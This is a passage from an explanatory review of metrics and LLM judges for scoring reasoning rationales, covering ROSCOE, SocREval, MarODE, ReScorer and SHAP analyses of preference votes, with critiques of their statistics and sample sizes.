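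If no scores are tied, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + D)/2, so a D of 0.638 means that the metric ranks a sound rationale above a flawed one about 82% of the time. If there are ties, the same formula counts each tied pair as half right, and the result equals the AUC. For ratings from 1 to 5, the calculation uses every pair of rationales that the raters scored differently.

### Which errors the best scores detect

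The table gives the highest correlation that any of ROSCOE's reference-free scores reached on each dataset, and the score and error behind it.

| Dataset | Highest D | Pairs in the right order | ROSCOE score | Error marked by raters | Rationales with that error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.824 | 91% | Repetition-Step | Redundancy | 25 of 210 |
| GSM8K | 0.638 | 82% | Repetition-Step | Redundancy | 13 of 200 |
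| e-SNLI | 0.799 | 90% | Repetition-Token | Hallucination | 4 of 151 |
| COSMOS | 0.658 | 83% | Repetition-Step | Redundancy | 15 of 195 |
| SemEval | 0.535 | 77% | Repetition-Step | Redundancy | 19 of 209 |

On four of the five datasets, the headline result is that a repetition score can identify rationales that raters considered redundant. That is useful, but much narrower than recognising bad reasoning. The e-SNLI figure is odder because it pairs a repetition score with invented information and is based on four rationales. Elsewhere in the paper, Golovneva and colleagues analyse only errors that occur at least ten times in a dataset. Under that rule, the best e-SNLI figure would be 0.617, again for redundancy.

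These figures are also the highest statistically significant results from about 200 correlations per dataset, since ROSCOE has 23 reference-free versions, counting different embedding models, and there are nine kinds of error. Even if no score were related to any error, about ten of the 200 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The redundancy result is probably real, since it recurs across datasets, but its size is uncertain. With only 13 redundant rationales, a standard approximation puts the margin of error on GSM8K's 82% at roughly 14 points either way.

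ROSCOE does worse on the errors that raters marked most often. On GSM8K, 81 of the 200 rationales lacked a necessary step. The best ROSCOE score for that error had a D of 0.354, meaning it put 68% of pairs in the right order. The figures are 67% for contradicting the problem (56 rationales), 64% for commonsense errors (58) and 61% for faulty logic (57). Each figure is for the score that worked best on that error, and someone using the metrics on new data would have to guess which score that is.

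A score that detects one type of error can be misleading about another. On e-SNLI, one version of Repetition-Step had a D of 0.484 for redundancy and −0.501 for missing steps. A rationale that leaves out steps has less text in which repetition can occur, so the score tends to rank it above a complete one. The score would favor Rationale A in the pens example for the same reason.

Some of the strongest associations in the study are in the wrong direction. BARTScore, an older metric that measures how easily a language model can predict the rationale from the problem, had a D of −0.835 for redundancy on DROP, probably because text that restates the problem is easy to predict from it. With its sign reversed, BARTScore would have beaten ROSCOE's best score. ROSCOE's own measure of natural wording had a D of −0.332 with overall quality on GSM8K, meaning that experts tended to give lower ratings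 to rationales with more predictable wording. This relationship was slightly stronger than the best one in the intended direction (0.322).

For overall quality, the best reference-free ROSCOE score on each dataset had a D between 0.18 and 0.32, so it agreed with the experts on 59% to 66% of the pairs they had rated differently. A different score was best on each of the five datasets.

### Different problems and different scales

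Each of these rationales answers a different question, so every pair in the calculation compares answers to two different problems. A metric can do well on such pairs by responding to the problem itself. For example, long problems with many quantities may produce both more mistakes and more steps that resemble each other, which would lower Repetition-Step where raters find errors. That wouldn't help in choosing between A and B, which answer the same question about pens. Differences between problems can also hide a metric's ability to separate two answers to one problem. The validation therefore doesn't measure how well ROSCOE would compare two rationales for the same question.

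Somers' D also depends only on the order of the scores within a dataset, not on their scale. Suppose one dataset has a sound rationale that scores 0.97 and a flawed one that scores 0.93, while another has a sound one that scores 0.90 and a flawed one that scores 0.80. D is a perfect 1 in each dataset. When the two datasets are pooled, the sound rationale from the second scores below the flawed one from the first, so one of the four sound-flawed pairs is in the wrong order and D falls to 0.5.

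Golovneva and colleagues found this kind of drift in their own scores and in the older metrics they tested. Because of it, a cut-off that suited EntailmentBank, a dataset of deductive science explanations, would have rejected nearly everything in EQASC, a commonsense dataset. Anyone using such a score as a filter has to reset the cut-off for each kind of question, which requires some labelled examples.

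### GPT-4 on the same rationales

He et al. tested GPT-4 as a judge on four of the five sets of rationales, leaving out SemEval because its annotations were not public. They compared GPT-4's overall score with the experts' rating of overall quality, once with a plain prompt and once with the full SocREval prompt, which has GPT-4 answer the question and analyse the rationale before scoring it. For ROSCOE and ReCEval, they used whichever score did best on each dataset.

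| Somers' D with overall quality | GSM8K | e-SNLI | DROP | COSMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE, best reference-free score | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| ReCEval, best score | 0.36 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4, full SocREval prompt | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

The judge clearly outperforms the older metrics, even though they had the benefit of hindsight. Much of its gain on GSM8K seems to come from solving the problem. When He and colleagues removed the instruction to answer the question first, D fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Removing either of the other two additions left it almost unchanged, at 0.81 or 0.83. The experts gave low ratings to most rationales with wrong answers, so a judge that can work out the right answer can already predict much of the rating. Solving the problem would not help it distinguish the two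 rationales in the pens example, because both reach $8.

A metric can also rank rationales well without giving them the right scores. Across the four datasets, the full prompt raised the average D from 0.40 to 0.58, but GPT-4 gave exactly the experts' rating only 52% of the time, up from 48%. Extra analysis can introduce mistakes. In one problem, a player scores 4 points and then 25% more, and the rationale correctly takes the second score to be 5. The experts rated this rationale 5 out of 5, as did GPT-4 with the plain prompt. With a version of the prompt that asked for an analysis first, GPT-4 objected that the second score should be "5 points" instead of "5", then rated the rationale 2.

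He and colleagues also compared GPT-4's overall score with the experts' marks for each kind of error. The next table gives the results for the plain prompt, with Golovneva and colleagues' count of rationales containing each error in brackets.

| Error | GSM8K | e-SNLI | DROP | COSMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 0.66 (81) | −0.04 (40) | 0.33 (109) | 0.28 (99) |
| Contradicts the problem | 0.51 (56) | 0.65 (15) | 0.55 (19) | 0.29 (44) |
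| Faulty logic | 0.54 (57) | 0.29 (17) | 0.22 (20) | −0.04 (48) |
| Commonsense error | 0.51 (58) | 0.43 (5) | 0.49 (3) | −0.06 (18) |
| Redundancy | 0.33 (13) | 0.07 (14) | 0.27 (25) | 0.39 (15) |
| Hallucination | 0.61 (8) | 0.33 (4) | 0.54 (4) | 0.39 (9) |
| Grammar | −0.16 (4) | −0.16 (5) | 0.14 (8) | −0.09 (8) |
| Repetition | 0.82 (2) | none | −0.25 (2) | −0.34 (3) |
| Wrong arithmetic | 0.27 (7) | −0.15 (1) | 0.16 (2) | none |

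The scores' correlations with human error marks are near zero or negative for grammar on every dataset except DROP, for repetition on DROP and COSMOS, for arithmetic and missing steps on e-SNLI, and for logic and commonsense on COSMOS. Many of these correlations are based on too few errors to be meaningful. For example, the negative correlation for arithmetic depends on a single rationale.

Missing steps on e-SNLI and faulty logic on COSMOS are different, because the experts marked those errors in 40 and 48 rationales respectively. The full prompt raised D for missing steps on e-SNLI from −0.04 to 0.41, but on COSMOS it reached only 0.03 for logic and 0.06 for commonsense. The best ROSCOE score for logic on COSMOS reached 0.35. ROSCOE's best scores also beat the full prompt on redundancy in all four datasets, by 0.20 to 0.46. This comparison is uneven, because GPT-4 gave one score for general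 quality and wasn't asked to look for redundancy. Still, a single overall score evidently can't replace a list of specific errors.

The experts' own ratings show something similar. He and colleagues compared each expert rating of overall quality with the errors marked in the same rationale. The average Somers' D was 0.49 for missing steps and 0.44 for coherence, but only 0.10 for redundancy and 0.04 for hallucination. The two low figures may reflect how rare these errors were more than how little the experts cared about them. Somers' D depends on which variable is the reference. If it is the quality rating, a rare error can't produce a high D, because most pairs of rationales tie on that error. On GSM8K, only 8 rationales contained a hallucination, so only 8% of all pairs combine a rationale that has one with a rationale that doesn't.

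### Labels for single steps

A more direct test is whether an LLM judge gives each step the same label as a person. Do and colleagues built two sets of 100 solutions to test this, MRa-GSM8K from school-level problems and MRa-MATH from harder competition problems. Half of the solutions in each set contained an error. Three experts in mathematics teaching labelled every step as relevant or not and as coherent or not, and the correctness labels came from earlier datasets. The LLM judges either saw the whole solution or used CaSE, which hides the steps after the one being judged.

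With GPT-4o as the judge, CaSE matched the experts on 84% to 93% of steps, depending on the set and the attribute. But most steps are good, which inflates accuracy. If 90% of steps are relevant, a judge that calls every step relevant is right 90% of the time but misses all the irrelevant ones.

Do and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1. The F1 score for a label is low if the judge misses many of the steps that deserve it or gives it to many that don't. Macro-F1 is the average over both labels, so the few bad steps count as much as the many good ones. The judge that approves everything would score about 0.47. Given whole solutions from MRa-GSM8K, the small model Phi-3.5-mini was 89.6% accurate on relevance and GPT-4o was 89.7% accurate. But their macro-F1 scores were 0.52 and 0.73, so Phi-3.5-mini did little better than the judge that approves everything.

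| GPT-4o with CaSE | Accuracy, MRa-GSM8K | Macro-F1, MRa-GSM8K | Accuracy, MRa-MATH | Macro-F1, MRa-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 91.5% | 0.74 | 87.3% | 0.71 |
| Coherence | 90.3% | 0.77 | 83.6% | 0.70 |
| Correctness | 92.7% | 0.79 | 92.2% | 0.82 |

On the harder problems, GPT-4o agreed more closely with the human labels on correctness than on relevance or coherence. This fits the view that people can tell whether a calculation is right more easily than whether a step belongs in the solution.

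How much CaSE appears to help also depends on whether we use accuracy or macro-F1. When Qwen3-32B judged correctness on MRa-MATH, hiding the later steps raised accuracy from 84.0% to 95.9%, but macro-F1 fell slightly, from 0.82 to 0.81. The judge agreed with the experts on many more steps but didn't get better at distinguishing good steps from bad ones.

### Planted errors and real ones

Metrics do much better on errors that researchers plant. Golovneva and colleagues damaged half of the human-written rationales in six datasets, for example by repeating a step, negating one or changing a number. ROSCOE's best scores had a D above 0.9 on most of these datasets, and on EQASC they perfectly separated rationales with a duplicated step from the rest. An exact copy of a step is about the easiest error for a similarity score to detect, and Golovneva and colleagues had also trained their embedding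 model on the same kinds of damage. But no reference-free score consistently detected deleted steps across datasets, although missing steps were the most common error in GPT-3's rationales.

Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026), in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, tested the scores on a different set of errors. They had five language models write rationales about political claims, then applied up to six of fourteen kinds of damage to each and checked whether scores fell as the damage increased. ROSCOE's similarity scores, which had done very well on ROSCOE's own test, had a D of only 0.11 to 0.14. The texts and the grading also differed between the two tests, so the drop has more than one possible cause. Still, it supports the researchers' view that ROSCOE's near-perfect results depended on the particular errors its designers had planted.

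Their own metric, MarODE, combines three parts. The first treats the steps as a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Jumps between steps with similar embeddings are more likely, and the score is the share of jumps that land on a neighbouring step, so a rationale scores highly if each step is most similar to the ones just before and after it. This part would not penalise rationale B for its false price, because it measures only similarity between steps. The second part penalises redundancy and uses a differential equation to track whether the steps keep heading in one direction. The third uses an entailment model to compare the steps with any available evidence.

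The paper's headline claim is that MarODE improves on earlier metrics by more than 250%. That figure comes from the damaged rationales, where D was about 0.27 for MarODE and about 0.07 for the average of ROSCOE's scores. This is equivalent to putting roughly 64% of pairs in the right order instead of 54%.

The test against people is separate. Three expert evaluators judged 600 rationales, 150 from each of four reasoning datasets.

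| Somers' D with expert judgement | EntailmentBank | ProofWriter | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarODE | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| ROSCOE, average of scores | −0.01 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| ReCEval | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| LLM judge | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

MarODE is the most consistent of the four, although ReCEval beats it on StrategyQA. But MarODE ranks only 58% to 67% of pairs in the same order as the experts, and its correlations are lower than GPT-4's with the full SocREval prompt in the earlier study. The LLM judge in the present study did no better than chance on three datasets.

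Differences between the rationales probably explain much of this contrast. Nandi and colleagues chose theirs as high-quality reference examples, whereas GPT-3 wrote the earlier ones and often left out a step or got the answer wrong. If nearly all the rationales are good, an LLM judge may give most of them the same score, and ties pull D towards zero. So a metric that can reject poor reasoning may be little help in ranking rationales that are all good.

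In *ReScorer* (2024), Mohta, de Silva and colleagues looked for an inexpensive way to spot bad explanations at Amazon, where a language model was deciding whether products fitted written policies. They found ROSCOE hard to align with human judgement because it produces many scores with no rule for weighing them, and some of the scores penalise good explanations. For example, an explanation that quotes an ungrammatical product listing loses marks for grammar.

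ReScorer uses logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to learn weights for 14 ROSCOE scores from human labels. Its Somers' D was 0.62, against 0.03 for ROSCOE and 0.55 for an LLM judge, and the authors report these differences as improvements of 59% and 7%. They had created most of the bad explanations in this test by attaching explanations to the wrong products. When the mismatched explanation usually came from a different policy, ReScorer's D was 0.96, while a plain average of the same 14 scores had a D of −0.02. The scores clearly contained useful information that equal weighting had cancelled out.

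On the human labels alone, the order reverses. ReScorer's D was −0.11, compared with 0.21 for the ROSCOE average and 0.23 for the LLM judge. But annotators rated only 52 of the 2,962 genuine explanations as low quality, which leaves about ten for the test set. A scorer that picks 0 or 1 at random has an expected D of zero, but one scored −0.31 on the same test, so chance alone could explain the differences between the three methods.

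## Do the scores predict which of two rationales people choose?

The most direct study of which rationale people choose is a paper that Li and colleagues presented at a COLM 2025 workshop. They asked which attributes of a rationale explain people's votes and concluded that correctness, plausibility and completeness matter most. But the paper doesn't report how often these attributes predict a vote correctly.

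### How the study scored the rationales

The votes came from Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask about anything, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out the questions about mathematics and logic, which left 1,367. They say they also kept only the reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and report 80. But MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues built, has only 80 questions in total, so this filter seems to have removed nothing. The MT-Bench results therefore probably include requests for stories and role play, for which an attribute such as arithmetic accuracy means little.

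The study uses twelve attributes:

| Attribute | What the scorer judges |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether every step and answer is right |
| Arithmetic accuracy | Whether the calculations are right |
| Plausibility | Whether the rationale sounds right, "regardless of truth" |
| Completeness | Whether it explains all the necessary steps or evidence |
| Informativeness | Whether it adds relevant detail |
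| Conciseness | Whether it is as short as it can be without losing information |
| Repetition | Whether it avoids needless repetition |
| Faithfulness | Whether the model's actual computation, or the evidence provided, supports it |
| Hallucination | Whether it avoids adding information that the source lacks |
| Self-consistency | Whether its steps avoid contradicting one another |
| Source consistency | Whether it avoids contradicting the problem |
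| Grammar | Whether it is clear and grammatical |

Some of these scores overlap by definition. A wrong calculation lowers both arithmetic accuracy and correctness. Faithfulness combines two ideas, and a judge that sees only the text can't check the model's computation.

Three LLM judges scored the rationales. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash used a scale from 0 to 1, while OLMo 32B used 0 to 10 because its scores were more reliable on that scale. Higher scores were always better, so a rationale with no repetition scored 1 for repetition. Each judge scored all twelve attributes in response to a single prompt. The paper's three first authors also scored a random sample of rationales, and the analysis used the average of their scores.

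Li and colleagues also computed ROSCOE scores but left them out of the main analysis. They found the scores noisy and very sensitive to a rationale's style. ROSCOE also needs text divided into steps, and many chatbot replies aren't written that way. The appendix plots ROSCOE scores for chosen and rejected rationales but gives no accuracy, so the study doesn't establish how well the scores predict votes.

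### LightGBM and SHAP

Li and colleagues then used the scores to predict the votes with LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees. One tree might raise the predicted chance that people prefer a rationale if its correctness is above 0.7, and lower it otherwise. LightGBM fits each new tree to the remaining errors and adds up the adjustments from all the trees. This lets it learn combinations, such as conciseness helping only when a rationale is complete.

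A model with many trees is hard to read, so they used SHAP to work out how much each attribute contributed. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and reveals the attributes one at a time. The order matters, because an attribute adds less if a similar one is already known. SHAP therefore averages each attribute's effect over every possible order. With two attributes, the formula is

contribution of attribute 1 = ½ [(v(1) − v(none)) + (v(1, 2) − v(2))]

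where v is the prediction when only the attributes in brackets are known.

Suppose the model is predicting whether people will prefer rationale B in the pens example, which sounds convincing but contains a false price. The numbers are invented:

| What the model knows about B | Predicted chance that people prefer B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| High plausibility | 0.62 |
| Low correctness | 0.36 |
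| Both | 0.44 |

Plausibility contributes ½ [(0.62 − 0.50) + (0.44 − 0.36)] = +0.10. Correctness contributes ½ [(0.36 − 0.50) + (0.44 − 0.62)] = −0.16. Their sum, −0.06, equals the final prediction minus the starting point (0.44 − 0.50).

To rank attributes across a dataset, the analysis averages the absolute values of their contributions. For example, if A's contributions were −0.04 for plausibility and +0.12 for correctness, and B's had absolute values of 0.10 and 0.16, the averages would be 0.07 and 0.14, so correctness would rank first.

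### The ranking

The next table gives the five most influential attributes for each set of scores, in order. A minus sign means that a higher score made the model less likely to predict that people would prefer the rationale.

| Votes | GPT-4o scores | Gemini scores | OLMo scores | Authors' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Plausibility, correctness, informativeness, completeness, arithmetic accuracy | Correctness, plausibility, completeness, informativeness, conciseness (−) | Correctness, informativeness, faithfulness, plausibility, conciseness | Completeness, plausibility, arithmetic accuracy, correctness, repetition |
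| MT-Bench | Plausibility, correctness, completeness, conciseness (−), informativeness (−) | Completeness, correctness, informativeness, conciseness, arithmetic accuracy | Completeness, source consistency (−), correctness, conciseness, informativeness (−) | Correctness, self-consistency, informativeness, completeness, source consistency (−) |

Correctness is in all eight lists and completeness in seven. Plausibility is in only five, and just one of those is for MT-Bench. Informativeness is in seven lists, but with a negative sign in two. Conciseness is in five, also with a negative sign in two.

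These changes of sign can't all reflect what people want. On MT-Bench, conciseness counts against a rationale when GPT-4o does the scoring but in its favour when Gemini or OLMo does, even though the votes come from the same benchmark. The difference must come from how the judges scored conciseness or how LightGBM used the scores.

The difference between the two datasets could have more to do with who the raters were. Chatbot Arena visitors vote on answers to their own questions, whereas most MT-Bench raters were graduate students working through a fixed set. Different groups can give very different results for the same texts. Narayanan (2026) found in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* that one LLM judge's scores for a set of summaries correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with crowdworkers'.

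### Rating models by attribute

Li and colleagues also used the scores to compare the models that wrote the rationales. Chatbot Arena's usual ratings, which the paper calls Elo ratings, rise when people vote for a model's reply. For this comparison, they instead counted the rationale with the higher attribute score, averaged over the three LLM judges, as the winner. Each model received twelve ratings, one for each attribute.

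GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-v1 were the top three overall, much as they were in the ratings based on human votes. But Claude-v1 did poorly on repetition in both datasets, and on MT-Bench, GPT-3.5-Turbo did better than GPT-4 on self-consistency and arithmetic accuracy.

The last result is surprising, and there are two reasons to doubt it. Only a small part of MT-Bench is about mathematics. The paper also doesn't mention converting OLMo's scores to the 0–1 scale before averaging, and without that conversion, OLMo's scores would determine nearly every comparison. For example, if GPT-4o and Gemini both score one rationale 0.9 and another 0.6, while OLMo scores them 7 and 8, the averages are 2.93 and 3.07. The second rationale gets the higher average even though two of the three judges scored the first much higher.

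These ratings still reduce each comparison to a win or a loss, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.9.

### The missing accuracy figure

SHAP shows which attributes a fitted model uses, but not whether its predictions are accurate. If the votes were random, LightGBM would still fit patterns in them, and SHAP would still produce a top five. The usual safeguard is to fit the model on some questions and measure its accuracy on others. Li and colleagues don't report accuracy on held-out questions or on the training votes, so we can't tell whether the twelve attributes predict 55% of choices or 85%.

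A useful test would compare the model with simple alternatives, such as always choosing the longer rationale or the one with the right answer. It could also measure the size of the score differences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* uses a statistic called paired Cohen's d for this:

d = average of (chosen score − rejected score) / standard deviation of those differences

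If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0 corresponds to 50% accuracy and a d of 0.4 to about 66%. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) gives some reason to expect small d values from LLM judges. It found that judges nearly always gave high scores, often above 8 out of 10, to the responses people had chosen and only slightly lower scores to the rejected ones, and that many pairs tied.

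*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) provides better evidence that attribute scores can predict votes. Its dataset contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. A logistic regression, which weights each score and adds up the results, predicted these preferences from nine attribute scores as well as leading LLM evaluators did. Coherence and completeness had the most influence, so this much larger study supports Li and colleagues on completeness, although its answers are not necessarily rationales.

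### Why similar attributes make the ranking unstable

A model can be accurate and still give an unreliable ranking of attributes. This happens when two attributes usually favour the same rationale, because the votes then contain little information about which one people care about. Suppose that a judge scores 100 pairs for correctness and plausibility, with these results:

| Pairs | Number | Votes matching correctness | Votes matching plausibility |
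|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes favour the same rationale | 90 | 63 | 63 |
| The attributes favour different rationales | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| All pairs | 100 | 69 | 67 |

Correctness seems slightly more important than plausibility, but changing two of the hundred votes would reverse the ranking. If two of the six raters who followed correctness in the last ten pairs had voted the other way, the totals would be 67 for correctness and 69 for plausibility.

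Boosted trees, the kind of model that LightGBM builds, can turn this small difference into a large one. The first tree splits on whichever attribute is slightly ahead. This uses up most of what the two attributes have in common, so later trees have less reason to use the other. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, analysed this effect for equally informative attributes with a correlation of ρ. In their idealised model,

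credit for the attribute used first / credit for the other = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example, the two attributes agree on 90% of pairs, which gives a correlation of 0.8 if each favours the two sides equally often. The ratio is then 1/0.36, or about 2.8. Two votes could therefore determine whether correctness appears nearly three times as important as plausibility or about a third as important. Caraker and colleagues found a smaller ratio in practice, but the direction of the problem is the same.

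A lender's model might use income and the ratio of debt to income. If the lender retrains it 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. A survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68% of them. Similarly, *Characterizing the contribution of dependent features in XAI methods* (2023) compared five models with almost the same accuracy, about 84%, and SHAP ranked the features in a different order for each.

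LLM judges' scores for different attributes can be very similar. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), the correlations between criteria exceeded 0.93 on a popular benchmark of chatbot answers. At 0.93, the formula gives a ratio of 7.4. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found lower correlations for essays, between 0.48 and 0.79, and much of that correlation arose because good essays tend to be good in several ways. After an adjustment for essay quality, the halo effect, in which an impression of one trait affects the scores for others, was no stronger in any judge than in the more susceptible of two human raters. This partly answers the concern that the judges are biased, but the ranking is still in doubt, because SHAP has the same difficulty whether the correlation comes from biased scoring or from real quality.

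The single prompt may have made the correlations worse. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges score one criterion at a time in its main runs, following earlier advice for keeping one impression from influencing every score. Li and colleagues don't report the correlations between their attributes or whether the ranking changes when they refit the model.

In one example from their appendix, GPT-4o's scores hardly distinguish the attributes. The question gives some equations and asks for x − y in terms of z. The chosen rationale makes an algebraic error and reaches a wrong answer, but GPT-4o gave it 1.0 on all twelve attributes. The rejected rationale, which only restates the question, scored 0.2 or less on six attributes and 1.0 on the other six, including conciseness and source consistency.

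This could also help explain the odd minus signs. A reply that answers nothing is very short and can't contradict the problem, but people rarely choose it. If a dataset contains enough of these replies, LightGBM may learn to associate high conciseness or source consistency with rejection, even if people like concise rationales and dislike contradictions.

### Believable or correct?

The most important thing to establish is whether people follow correctness or plausibility. If they mostly reward correctness, developers can treat votes as rough evidence of good reasoning, but if they mostly reward plausibility, training on the votes will favour convincing but wrong rationales like B. The ranking doesn't show which they reward more. Plausibility ranks first on both datasets with GPT-4o's scores, while correctness ranks first on Chatbot Arena with Gemini's and OLMo's, and this difference could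 come from the instability described above.

The judges' correctness scores partly measure plausibility. When a judge misses an error, as GPT-4o did with the algebra, it marks the rationale as correct because it looks correct. A rater who missed the same error would vote for that rationale. The model would then learn that "correctness" predicts the vote, even though the rationale contains an error.

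The votes also compare models from 2023 that differed widely in strength. When one reply is wrong or empty and the other is sensible, correctness is bound to look important. Stronger models more often agree on the answer, as A and B do about the pens, so people have to choose based on the rest of the rationale. The ranking might be different for such pairs even if people's tastes had not changed.

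### Preference and matching attributes in research reports

Two studies from 2026 use much newer systems, although they compare long reports and not short rationales. In one, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested a benchmark for AI systems that search the scientific literature and write a report. An LLM judge gives each report four scores:

- Answer recall is the share of the necessary points that the report covers.
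- Answer relevance is the share of its paragraphs that address the question.
- Citation precision is the share of its citations that support the claims they are attached to.
- Citation recall is the share of its claims that the citations fully support.

The overall score is the average of the four. To check the scores, five experts read sets of three reports on the same question and ranked the reports in each set by preference, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes. The rankings covered 200 questions and gave 600 pairs, each judged by two experts.

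The overall score, which averages the individual scores, agreed with the experts' preferences on 51.6% of pairs, close to the 55.0% on which two experts agreed with each other. Both figures count ties as a third outcome, so guessing would get about 33%. The individual scores all did worse than the average, from 47.3% for answer recall down to 34.5% for answer relevance, which is hardly better than guessing. The average's advantage suggests that the experts cared about several attributes.

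Hwang and colleagues then asked the experts to rate the same four attributes as the judge and to give their preferences. In one round, the experts picked 20 questions in or near their own field. In another, they wrote 25 new questions about topics they knew very well. The table gives the share of pairs on which the judge's score agreed with each kind of human verdict.

| Judge's score | Questions picked: preference | Questions picked: same attribute | Questions written: preference | Questions written: same attribute |
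|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the score agreed more closely with ratings of the same attribute than with preference. With only 60 and 75 pairs in the samples, the margins of error run from about 9 to 13 points. The changes for citation precision are too small to interpret, but agreement for answer recall rises by more than 30 points in both rounds. The judge could tell reasonably well which report covered more of the expected points, but this didn't predict which report the expert preferred.

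Votes are therefore a poor way to validate a metric for one attribute, because raters also care about other things. The experts also differed in what they cared about. One expert's preferences followed their own ratings of relevance and recall, while another's depended more on citation recall, so no single set of weights would predict both experts' preferences.

Hwang and colleagues also tested how much agreement depends on the systems being compared. The overall score agreed with the experts on 83.7% of pairs when one system was strong and the other weak, but on only 43.4% when comparing the two best systems. The experts' agreement with each other also fell, from 73.1% to 55.3%. Accuracy measured on votes from 2023, when the models compared varied widely in quality, could therefore greatly overstate accuracy on today's best systems.

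### Votes on data analyses

The other study, *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), has far more votes. Users upload their own data and describe what they want to know. Two AI agents then analyse the data and write reports, and the user chooses one without knowing which model produced it. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on work by 12 models.

Users gave reasons for 1,751 of the votes and could tick several for each vote. The most common reasons were that the chosen report was more complete (60.9%), was more accurate (48.5%) and had better charts (31.8%). This broadly fits Li and colleagues' finding about completeness and correctness. But people may not know or admit what influenced them, so Sun and colleagues also measured nine features of the analyses.

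The next table gives five of these. The first column of figures shows how often the report with more of a feature won. The other columns give odds ratios, the factor by which the odds of winning change when a report has one standard deviation more of the feature than its rival. An odds ratio of 1 means no change. For two evenly matched reports, an odds ratio of 1.68 means the chance of winning rises from 50% to 63%. Both sets of odds ratios adjust for the strength of the models, and the last column also holds the other eight features constant.

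| Feature | Wins | Odds ratio, feature alone | Odds ratio, all nine together |
|---|---|---|---|
| More figures | 57.2% | 1.51 | 1.68 |
| Longer running time | 69.3% | 1.83 | 1.59 |
| More tables | 68.7% | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| More words | 68.3% | 1.28 | 0.81 |
| More pages | 50.4% | 1.31 | 0.73 |

Word and page counts illustrate the problem with correlated attributes. Each is linked to winning when taken alone, but both odds ratios fall below 1 when the other features are held constant. Their 95% intervals include 1 (0.52 to 1.26 for words, 0.45 to 1.14 for pages), so the data don't establish an effect in either direction. Without those intervals, a reader could easily mistake the change of sign for evidence that users dislike long reports, and Li and colleagues' top-five lists give signs without intervals.

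Figures, tables and running time are more clearly associated with votes, but the associations may not be causal. A model that produces a better analysis may also draw more charts to present it. Sun and colleagues also don't report how accurately the nine features predict new votes.

### How often LLM judges make the same choice

Sun and colleagues then gave 500 of the pairs to three LLM judges and had each choose one of the two reports, as the users had. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with 66.2% of the users' votes, MiMo V2.6 Pro with 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 67.2%. There were no ties, so guessing would get 50%. Only one person voted on each pair, so we can't tell how often a second person would have sided with a judge that disagreed with the user.

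A judge can reach well above 50% agreement without measuring what it is supposed to measure. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested judges that were blind to the quality in question, and they still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. Superficial features such as length and formatting can be enough to reach that level of agreement. These datasets are different from DSArena, but the results make 66% less impressive.

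Users chose the report with more figures in 69.7% of the sampled pairs, compared with an average of 56.7% for the judges. For the report with more pages, the rates were 68.9% and 57.6%. The judges were more likely than the users to choose the analysis that had used more tools, and they gave more weight to validation and statistical support in their explanations.

The two largest gaps, for figures and pages, are questionable. Across all 2,038 votes, the report with more figures won only 57.2% of the time and the one with more pages only 50.4%, compared with 69.7% and 68.9% in the 500-pair sample. These differences are too large to be due to chance if the sample was random, and the paper doesn't explain them. The judges' rate for figures is almost the same as the users' rate across all the votes, so users' apparent preference for figures may partly reflect which pairs were in the sample.

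Sun and colleagues also looked at 37 pairs that come closer to separating correctness from appeal, because the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The three judges chose the more correct report in 78.4%, 67.6% and 78.4% of these pairs, while users chose it in 40.5%. In one pair, about survival analysis, the user preferred the report with stronger charts, but all three judges chose the other. Two of them cited its proper handling of incomplete data.

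This is the most relevant evidence here on whether people follow correctness when another feature favors the less correct report, but it is weak. With 37 pairs, the users' rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 56%, so they may have been evenly split. The judges also decided which report was more correct, so their choices were likely to match. Showing that users really chose the worse report would require an independent check of the analyses. Experiments that change one feature at a time have tested the effects of features such as length and assertive wording more directly.

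### A claim about human preference without human votes

Some papers don't use human votes. *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Alignment Score meant to measure how closely a model's reasoning matches reasoning that people prefer. The score compares the model's rationale with a reference rationale in three stages.

First, an entailment model takes every pair of steps within a rationale and gives probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neither. The method then calculates the entropy of those three probabilities, which is low when the entailment model is confident and high when it is unsure:

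H = −Σ p log₂ p

Finally, it compares the pattern of entropies in the two rationales. The score is 100 if the patterns match and falls as they diverge.

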